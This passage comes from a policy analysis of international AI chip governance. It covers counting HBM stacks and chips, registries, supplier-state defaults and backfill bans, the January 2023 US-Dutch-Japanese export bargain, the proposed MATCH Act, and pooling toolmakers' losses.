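which is enough for 1,250 chips. A thief who takes 1,000 stacks from every shipment gets 100,000. Adding up the differences over a year, as the Korean count should do, would expose the theft.

The memory count ends at the packaging plant. For finished chips, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends random audits of the register instead of a full inventory. If 1 percent of the registered chips are missing, auditors who check 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The auditors have to choose the chips themselves and give little notice.

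Neither method finds chips that companies sold before the counting began. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.1 million of the others to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

### Who should hold the records

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global registry of chipmakers' production volumes, technical specifications and sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a register that would follow each chip from fabrication to destruction. One central registry would make comparisons easy, but it would expose companies' plans to anyone who could read it.

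The MIRI draft requires its technical body to protect commercial secrets, but also to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. South Korea would have good reason to refuse to provide details of Samsung's and SK hynix's sales, because the body would pass them to the home governments of their competitors, Micron and CXMT.

The members could compare records without sharing all the details. Each company would keep its detailed files and give copies only to the government that supervises it. A small joint office, in a country without a leading chip company, would receive each side's quarterly totals for every supplier-buyer pair, with codes in place of names. If the two totals agreed within a set margin, nobody would open the files. If they didn't, a few auditors would read the files on the companies' premises and report only the size and cause of the gap.

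Codes offer limited protection because people in the industry can guess who bought a million stacks. The office should never publish figures for single companies, and members should make leaks a crime. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency already face criminal penalties for leaks, according to the MIRI researchers.

### How much one default matters

A default is a state's failure to perform its assigned duty. How much damage it does depends on whether other states guard the same stage or different ones. Suppose each supplier state restrains its companies with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Since a chip needs every stage, a restriction fails completely only if no stage holds. With three stages and one supplier state at each, all three fail together with probability

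0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent

A single stage with two supplier states is much weaker. Either state can supply the buyer, so the stage holds only if both restrain their companies, which happens with probability

0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent

A stage with *m* supplier states holds with probability *p*ᵐ, where *p* is the chance that each state performs. If *p* is 0.7, a restriction on Dutch scanners, Taiwanese packaging, and memory from South Korea and the United States would hold at one or more stages with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.51, or 95 percent.

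The figure of 0.7 is only an illustration, and the three-stage result depends heavily on the stages failing independently. The United States, for instance, supplies several stages. If a restriction covered American design software, memory and etching tools, an American default would defeat all three at once, and the restriction would hold only 70 percent of the time.

States may also default for the same reason, such as Chinese retaliation against every member or a trade deal that ends American pressure on its allies. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a shock that makes every state default. To keep its overall rate at 70 percent, each state must then perform 87.5 percent of the time when there is no shock. Three stages with one supplier state each would fail together about 20 percent of the time instead of 2.7 percent. But at the stage with two supplier states, the chance that both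 perform would rise from 49 to 61 percent, because their defaults would tend to coincide.

States may also do less because they expect others to act. If each of three governments therefore did its duty only 40 percent of the time, all three would fail together 21.6 percent of the time.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one stage holds |
|---|---|
| One stage, two supplier states | 49% |
| One stage, one supplier state | 70% |
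| Three stages that all need the United States | 70% |
| Three stages, one supplier state each, governments relying on one another | 78% |
| Three stages, one supplier state each, 20% chance of a common shock | 80% |
| Three stages, one supplier state each, independent | 97% |

The table assumes that production stops entirely if the controls at any one stage hold, which is false for any input with suppliers outside the agreement. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent. If the other tenth belonged to such suppliers, they could still package enough chips for many large clusters even if Taiwan enforced its refusal perfectly.

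The calculation also ignores how slowly tool duties act. If only the refusal to sell scanners held, it would count the restriction as intact.

### What the other states owe after a default

Suppose the United States lets Micron supply a laboratory that the members had agreed to refuse. South Korea has kept its own promise and can argue that it never agreed to make up for other members' failures. If the others always do so, each member also has less reason to keep its promise. But the people an AI disaster would hurt had no part in the American decision, and South Korea took on its duty to protect them rather than as a favor to the United States.

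The second argument is stronger when another state can still prevent the harm without an unreasonable burden. If a state at one stage fails in its duty, that should therefore never release states at other stages from theirs, since their restraint now matters more. South Korea's position is different because it supplies the same stage as Micron. If Micron can deliver everything the laboratory wants, South Korea should be free to suspend its refusal to supply memory, but it should keep counting its memory stacks and reporting its sales.

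If one state fails to do its duty, another could take over through a substitute duty assigned in advance by the agreement. If the refusal to supply memory failed, Taiwan would stop TSMC from packaging the laboratory's chips. If Taiwan defaulted, South Korea and the United States would withhold memory for that order. If the Netherlands resumed servicing scanners at a barred factory, Japan would stop servicing the coating machines there. Each substitute duty should expire after perhaps six months unless the members renew it, and the other members should compensate the state that performs it.

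There should also be a limit on how much each state has to pay to cover another's unpaid share. In the earlier example of dividing a $1 billion budget, the Netherlands would pay just under $30 million and the United States about $650 million. If the Dutch stopped paying, the other states' bills would rise by about 3 percent. If the United States stopped, the others would have to pay nearly three times as much. With payments capped at one and a half times each state's normal bill, they would raise only about $525 million, and the program would have to shrink by almost half until the United States paid what it owed.

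The MIRI draft focuses on the state that fails to meet its obligations. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then order more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself, so a chip agreement should deny the accused state a vote. A member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Taiwan or South Korea would have to give up the core of its chip industry to leave, which would discourage it from joining as well as from leaving.

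### Banning backfill

An agreement that gives different states different duties needs a rule against backfill, in which competing suppliers make the sales that one state has blocked. The MIRI draft has no separate rule of this kind. It hardly needs one for sales to non-members, because every member faces the same presumption of refusal.

Washington tried to arrange such a rule informally in 2023. While China was reviewing the security of Micron's products, the United States asked South Korea to urge Samsung and SK hynix not to replace the lost supply if Beijing banned Micron, the South China Morning Post reported, citing the *Financial Times*. KED Global's *S.Korea wary of tougher US anti-China moves for chipmakers* called this the first known time that Washington had asked an ally to take specific action of this kind.

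China then barred Micron from critical industries. The Japan Times (2023) reported, citing an unnamed person, that Seoul wouldn't encourage its companies to take Micron's market share, a much weaker position than forbidding them to do so. Brookings mentions commentators who thought the United States was hurting Korean business for its own benefit. Cooper, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, told The Korea Times (2023) that the allies had no mechanism yet for a united response.

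Under a backfill ban, when one member state refuses to license sales of a product to a customer, the others would license no more of that product, or of a close substitute, than their companies had sold that customer on average over the previous year. The ban should limit the licenses that governments issue rather than rely on an agreement among companies, because rivals that agreed not to compete for a customer could break competition law. States would accept the ban more easily if they agreed on it before anyone knew who would gain from it.

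Suppose Micron has been selling a customer 40,000 stacks a quarter, SK hynix 100,000 and Samsung 60,000. If Micron has to stop, SK hynix and Samsung could keep selling their combined 160,000 but couldn't replace Micron's 40,000. The customer would lose only a fifth of its supply, so the ban is a fallback for cases in which the members haven't all agreed to refuse. The reference year should end before negotiations start, or companies will increase their sales to raise the limit. The ban should also cover sales that a member loses to retaliation, as Micron did, because otherwise China could punish one supplier and reward another.

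### When the duties should start

A state that refuses sales before its competitors do loses money and prevents little. The agreement should therefore make the duty to refuse sales at each stage begin only when every state that supplies that stage has joined.

| Duty | States that must have joined |
|---|---|
| Counting and reporting | None besides the state itself |
| Refusing EUV scanners | Netherlands |
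| Refusing immersion DUV scanners | Netherlands and Japan |
| Refusing HBM | South Korea and United States |
| Refusing CoWoS packaging | Taiwan |

The MIRI draft sets deadlines that run from its entry into force, such as 120 days for members to move their chip clusters into declared facilities, but it doesn't say which states must join before it takes effect. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, factories and cloud access, and that access to supervised computing power would attract others. That reasoning fits setting the conditions for entry into force separately for each stage of the supply chain, because a country's absence does little harm unless it supplies the stage in question.

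The last supplier to join can hold up a stage and demand concessions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gave 44 named countries that power by requiring all of them to ratify it, and it has never entered into force. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and took effect in 1989. A condition based on share of HBM output could work similarly. At present market shares, an 80 percent threshold would let the memory duty start with South Korea alone, while a 90 percent threshold would require the United States too. The lower threshold prevents an American veto but leaves Micron free to sell, so it makes sense only if the United States has at least accepted the backfill ban.

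Governments could file their commitments confidentially with the joint office and keep them secret until the refusal takes effect, to limit stockpiling while they wait for the last signature. If the last supplier hasn't joined within a year, the others should be free to withdraw those commitments, but their counting duties should continue.

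## Settling who bears which duty, and at what cost

Governments rarely volunteer to give up sales, so somebody has to persuade or force a state to accept a duty before it can file a commitment. The United States has tried two methods with the allies that make chipmaking tools and is considering a third. In January 2023 it made a deal with the Netherlands and Japan. In December 2024 it claimed control over tools made abroad but exempted countries it considered aligned. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would set allies a deadline and apply American rules to any that missed it. All three aim to hold back China's chip industry, not to make AI safer, but a safety agreement would involve many of the same governments, companies and losses.

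### The bargain of January 2023

In October 2022 the United States cut its own toolmakers off from much of China's advanced chip industry without waiting for its allies. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lost sales at once while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling, so the American companies urged Washington to get the Netherlands and Japan to impose controls too. President Biden met the Japanese and Dutch prime ministers at the White House in January 2023, and officials from the three governments concluded their talks on January 27.

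The three governments published no text of their agreement. The Dutch government told parliament about its new controls on March 8, and Japan announced its own on March 31. Each country wrote its own list under its own law, and neither named China as the target. The secrecy made the agreement easier to accept, because the Dutch and Japanese governments could present the result as a national decision and give Beijing less reason to retaliate. But no parliament or company could check what the three governments had promised each other.

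The rules that followed set no common policy on servicing, forbidden buyers or components, and they left out ASML's older immersion machines. Germany and South Korea took no part. No government offered to make up another's losses. Even after the deal, Japan took 177 days to bring its rules into force and the Netherlands took 217, and Chinese buyers used the delay to stock up.

The bargain has lasted, though. The Netherlands and Japan have since extended their controls, which are based on their own laws and so would remain in force if Washington changed its policy.

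### An exemption for aligned countries

The United States has another way to control allied tools, the foreign direct product rule. The rule dates from 1959 but became a major instrument in 2020, when Washington used it to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In July 2024, press reports said that American officials had warned allies they might apply it to chipmaking tools. In December they did. Under that version, a machine made abroad needs an American license if it meets four conditions:

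1. It is on a list of advanced tools, which includes certain etching, deposition and lithography machines.
2. It has a link to American technology. Somebody may have made it with American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment depends on them. It is also enough if the machine contains a chip from such a plant, as almost every modern machine does.
3. It is going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
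4. It ships from a country that the United States has not exempted.

Suppose a South Korean company builds a listed deposition tool with no American parts except a $5 controller chip. Under the ordinary test for foreign goods, the United States claims control over a shipment to China only if controlled American content exceeds a set share of the machine's value, usually 25 percent. Under the 2024 rule, the controller chip alone means the company needs an American license. The same machine shipped from Japan would not need one.

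The exemption covered 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and most of the rest of the EU. It left out South Korea and Taiwan, as well as Israel, Singapore and Malaysia, where American toolmakers have plants. Washington presented the exemption as a reward for countries that had comparable controls or that it expected to adopt them. It applied this test loosely, since most of the 33 make no advanced chipmaking tools, and the Dutch and Japanese rules still differed from the American ones on servicing and on which buyers were barred.

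The exemption appeals to an ally because it lets the ally keep its own licensing office in charge, as the Netherlands did when it took over licensing of ASML's older immersion machines. But an exempt country has no vote on the list, and the United States can withdraw the exemption at any time. A safety agreement could use the same kind of exemption if it published the conditions and automatically exempted any state that met them.

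### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act would replace this loose reward with a deadline. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 2, 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, led a Senate version.

An "allied supplier country" is any country that makes covered equipment and is not a "country of concern," a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill doesn't name the allies. Covered equipment includes components, so Germany would probably qualify for its optics and lasers, even though it builds no scanners.

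A tool or component is covered if American officials find that no country of concern makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's. All immersion DUV scanners are covered automatically, along with the tools that make the vertical connections in stacked memory.

Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, officials would have to list the covered tools and the Chinese factories subject to special restrictions. They would also have to start asking allies to adopt two controls. One would deny licenses for covered tools throughout China. The other would deny licenses for nearly anything sent to the listed factories, and for servicing there. The listed factories include those of Chinese toolmakers, so the second control would also cut off the foreign parts that these toolmakers still buy.

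After 150 days, officials would have to certify that every allied supplier country had matching controls, or name those that did not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete, verifiable steps. After that, the United States would claim jurisdiction over equipment from the countries named, either directly or by restricting essential American components. For example, it could forbid the use of an American light source in a scanner bound for China.

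An ally could still be released from the American controls if it later adopted the controls itself. American officials "may" then end theirs, but they don't have to. If the ally weakened its rules after that, the officials would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days.

The 150 days look too short, because Japan and the Netherlands both took longer in 2023, when they had already agreed on what to do. With the full extension, both would have finished in time.

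#### The test for a comparable product

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) makes the test more precise. Chinese production counts as sufficient only if it could meet 75 percent of current demand from all countries of concern. Chinese tools count as comparable only if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to buy them as the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision.

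A type of etching machine would stay covered if Chinese chipmakers wanted 100 and Chinese companies could make only 60. It would also stay covered if Chinese companies could make 80 but Intel would still prefer Lam Research's machine.

A numerical threshold is better than an undefined "high volume" because an ally can dispute a number. The comparison with the market leader is less suitable for AI risk, because a factory can make AI chips with a machine that Intel would never buy. The restriction could therefore continue long after it had stopped preventing much. Both original bills also fix the comparison on the day the law takes effect, so a tool China mastered later could remain covered.

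#### Later drafts

The House Foreign Affairs Committee softened the bill in April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) gave allies 240 days. In June, Baumgartner offered the bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill. That amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), used the same timetable.

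| Provision | House bill, April | Senate bill, April | House amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licenses for covered tools | Denied | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Denied | Denied | License required |
| Chinese tools compared with | Market leader's | Market leader's | US and allied products |
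| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

The June text drops the fixed date for the comparison, so an annual review could in principle end a tool's coverage. Several classes of equipment, however, would stay covered whatever China made. The text also directs American officials to identify the tools "in consultation with" allies.

All three versions exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China from the countrywide rule. The exemption matters a great deal to Samsung and SK hynix, which make ordinary memory there.

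#### What it leaves out

The MATCH Act assigns allies duties only for tools and for supplies to the listed factories. It would not make TSMC check its customers, require anyone to count stacks of HBM, or create a register of AI chips. It applies only to countries of concern, so it would not restrict what a reckless laboratory in California or London could buy. It contains no money for allies. The Senate bill calls "positive incentives" part of the best path to agreement but requires officials only to assess them and brief Congress.

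### Progress and objections

The House committee approved the bill on April 22. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's defense bill would include it. The House passed its defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Supporters then tried to shape the final text, and American Compass, a conservative think tank, describes a letter asking Congress to keep the three chip bills in it.

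In early December, Congress was still trying to include the MATCH Act in the final defense bill. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) predicted a mid-month vote and said the act was almost certain to pass as long as it stayed tied to the defense budget. The act was not yet law on December 5, and news reports that week still gave the deadline for allies as 150 days, not the 240 in the House amendment.

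#### The sponsors' case

The sponsors cite security and fairness. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts' office says the aim is to keep adversaries from buying tools from the United States or its partners that they can't build themselves. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office promises a "level playing field" for American and allied toolmakers.

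The security argument is strongest for etching and deposition tools, because an American refusal to sell achieves little if Tokyo Electron can fill the order. American toolmakers can also reasonably complain of unfairness there, since they lost sales to restricted Chinese companies while Tokyo Electron gained them. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so only the security argument can justify restricting it.

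#### The Dutch and European case

The Dutch objection is mainly about who decides. The foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill violated Dutch sovereignty (Xinhua, *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on December 2 and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. Dutch and European officials also object that the bill would speed up China's work on rival tools (Reuters, *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China*, 2026).

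The lower house of the Dutch parliament decided to write directly to the US Congress, an unusual step according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). Jetten said the cabinet would also send a letter, as reported in Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on November 30 that he shared the aim of preventing misuse but that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed." He also said there was "no leakage" from Europe. That may be true of illegal exports, but the American complaint is mostly about sales and servicing that European law allows.

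*Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Netherlands will ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if it passes. The request has some chance of success. The White House has told the EU only that the bill is Congress's initiative, according to a senior European official cited in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The House text also applies a provision of American export law that largely keeps such decisions out of the courts, so few people could sue the administration for enforcing the bill slowly. The same provision would make it hard for an allied toolmaker to challenge the controls in court.

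#### China's view

China's state-run *Global Times* presents the dispute as proof that Washington contains China at its allies' expense. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense* (Chen, 2026) quotes Ma Wei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who says the United States wants allies to bear part of the cost of its strategic competition. Xin Qiang of Fudan University thinks extraterritorial rules will undermine trust among the allies. These scholars have an obvious interest in dividing the allies, but they are right about the cost, because the bill leaves each ally to absorb its own losses.

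Beijing is also offering the Dutch an alternative. When Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen visited on November 25, the two governments reaffirmed that they would consult each other on export controls. China can punish the Dutch too, as it did in October 2025. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, and European carmakers soon ran short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order the next month.

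### What toolmakers stand to lose

Chinese customers provided 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, according to Chen, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. The other large toolmakers depend on China at least as much. In their fiscal years ending in 2025, China accounted for roughly 40 percent of sales at Tokyo Electron, a third at Lam Research and KLA, and 30 percent at Applied Materials. The House Select Committee put the five companies' combined Chinese sales at $38 billion in 2024, about 39 percent of their total.

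Estimates of ASML's loss under the MATCH Act vary widely. 葉 reports that JPMorgan expects a 10 percent cut in the company's 2028 revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. If China still accounted for a fifth of ASML's sales in 2028, JPMorgan's estimate would mean that ASML lost about half of its Chinese sales, while $9 billion is nearly all of ASML's 2025 sales there. The larger figure is best read as an upper limit, since the bill spares some buyers and ASML could sell some of the machines elsewhere.

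Servicing adds to the loss. ASML earned €8.2 billion worldwide from servicing and upgrades in 2025. If China's share of this income matched its share of total sales, China would account for about €2.4 billion a year. At first, only the income from listed factories would be at risk, but the rest would also shrink without new machines.

The longest-lasting cost to ASML could be sales lost to a Chinese competitor. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales only push Chinese companies to build their own tools faster. A competitor that developed under the House bill would still be there after the bill expired in five years. But SMIC began testing a Chinese DUV scanner while ASML was still selling immersion machines in China, so continued sales don't prevent a competitor from emerging. At most, the restriction causes ASML to suffer sooner a loss that it would probably face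 later.

### Pooling the losses

An agreement could make these losses easier to accept by adding them up and dividing the total by benefit. State *i* would receive

transfer = own loss − (share of benefit × total loss)

and would pay in if the result was negative.

Suppose a joint restriction on tools costs Dutch companies $4 billion in sales a year, and Japanese and American companies $2 billion each. If toolmakers keep about half of each sale after production costs, the Dutch lose $2 billion in profit and the Japanese and Americans lose $1 billion each, or $4 billion in all. The shares of benefit in the table are illustrative and roughly follow each state's chip income, with a small share for the Dutch and Japanese toolmakers.

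| State | Lost profit | Share of benefit | Part of the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.0 billion | 70% | $2.80 billion | Pays $1.80 billion |
| South Korea | 0 | 14% | $0.56 billion | Pays $0.56 billion |
| Taiwan | 0 | 10% | $0.40 billion | Pays $0.40 billion |
| Japan | $1.0 billion | 3% | $0.12 billion | Receives $0.88 billion |
| Netherlands | $2.0 billion | 3% | $0.12 billion | Receives $1.88 billion |

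Without the pool, the Netherlands would bear half the loss. With it, the Netherlands bears 3 percent and the United States 70.

South Korea would pay $560 million for losses in an industry where it is a small player. In return, because the pool would also cover memory, the other four states would pay South Korea if a later restriction fell on HBM while memory was plentiful. That protection justifies South Korea's payment only if the members commit to the pool before they know whose sales will suffer first.

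The pool should cover lost profit rather than lost revenue, because a company doesn't have to buy parts for a scanner it doesn't build. It should also subtract the profit on machines sold to someone else instead. Toolmakers would have an incentive to overstate the sales they had expected in China, so the calculation should start from their average sales there in years before the talks began. Payments could fall by a quarter of the original amount each year as companies found other customers, so there would be four payments, totaling $10 billion.

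Voters may not like paying one of Europe's most profitable companies for machines it didn't build. The money could go to the Dutch treasury instead, which could spend it on research or on the region around ASML. That would also avoid some trouble with EU rules on state aid to companies.

The bigger obstacle is Congress, which would have to vote to send $1.8 billion abroad every year. A levy on chip components might be easier to pass because the money would come from the industry. But the levy would have to be nearly 8 percent to raise $4 billion if the four largest designers spent what they did in 2025.

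### Returns other than money

The United States can offer access to its market more easily than cash. In August 2025 it promised the EU a 15 percent ceiling on chip tariffs. In return, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to work toward American technology security standards. Sixteen months later, 葉 describes European governments bracing for another round of American tariffs. A tariff promise is therefore poor compensation for a duty that lasts ten years, because the government that made the promise can withdraw it overnight, and the government that took on the duty can't recover the sales it gave up.

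Guaranteed access to American components would fit the duty better. The June version of the MATCH Act lists removing existing license exemptions for components as one way to pressure an ally. An agreement could instead promise that ASML and Tokyo Electron would keep receiving American parts without new licenses as long as their governments met their obligations. The promise would cost the American treasury nothing, and the toolmakers would value it highly.

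A voice in decisions may matter even more, since the Dutch complaint is about who makes the rules. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept a common list of restricted exports through CoCom, a committee in Paris in which every member had a veto. This made the list slow to change, but no member had to enforce a rule it had rejected.

The chip states could use a narrower veto. Adding a product to the list would need the consent of every state whose companies make it, plus a majority of the others. The Netherlands could then block the listing of scanners but could not, on its own, block the listing of South Korean memory. A producing state could still refuse consent to protect its companies' sales, so the states would have to set up the compensation pool first. The Dutch government would have much less reason to use its veto if it stood to lose 3 percent of the profit at stake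 rather than half.

### Leverage over the United States

American AI companies need Dutch lithography scanners, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. In theory, the supplier states could therefore make demands of Washington, such as stricter rules for American AI laboratories.

The most drastic threat, a Dutch cutoff of American AI companies, is also the least believable. The Netherlands would have to stop ASML from supplying factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where those companies' chips and memory are made. About four-fifths of ASML's expected sales in 2026 are outside China, and most of those are in these three places. The Dutch loss would be several times the worst estimate for the MATCH Act. The United States could also cut off the American parts that ASML needs to build its machines.

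South Korea could do damage faster by withholding HBM, but it depends on the United States for its defense and for tools in its factories. Taiwan depends on American protection more than any other chip state.

Acting together would help. Since 2023 the EU has had an anti-coercion instrument, which lets it restrict a foreign country's trade, investment and access to public contracts once member governments agree that the country is using economic pressure. French support has been cautious. President Macron said Europe "must show solidarity" with a member under pressure, and his trade minister said all EU instruments remained available but that France would not "react impulsively." The measures would have to hurt Washington more than the dispute was worth to it, without setting off retaliation against all of Europe's exports.

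The allies have a quieter and more realistic form of leverage, which is that the United States needs their help to make the controls work well. American officials can't inspect ASML's headquarters without Dutch permission, and the Dutch government knows more about ASML's exports than they do. If the MATCH Act passes, ASML would probably obey American law even without Dutch support, because it needs American parts and customers. But the Dutch government would be a much less useful ally if it resented the law and did only the minimum to help.

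The allies should bargain before a deadline expires. A government that adopts matching controls by then can ask for something in return, such as a vote on the tool list or the inclusion of American data centers in a chip register, while one that gives in later gets at most the removal of the American controls. The Netherlands, Japan and Germany would also do better to present one set of demands, because the bill lets Washington deal with each of them separately.

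### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, is the obvious place for such bargaining. Its declaration is non-binding and contains no voting rule or penalty. It doesn't require any member to refuse a sale, inspect a factory or compensate another member, and it doesn't stop a member from taking over sales that another has given up.

Membership hasn't protected states from American pressure either. The Netherlands was opposing the MATCH Act within months of joining, and South Korea, one of the first to sign, still faced tariff threats and uncertainty over licenses for its plants in China. The group also prefers growth to strict AI rules, which makes it an awkward place to assign safety duties.

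Still, it regularly brings together officials from most of the relevant countries, and one of the working groups planned under the San Francisco Declaration could draft the common list of tools that the 2023 bargain never produced. The signatories would have to invite the Netherlands and Taiwan, which did not join the declaration. The Netherlands makes the scanners and Taiwan's factories use the most advanced of them, so a list drawn up without either would settle very little.
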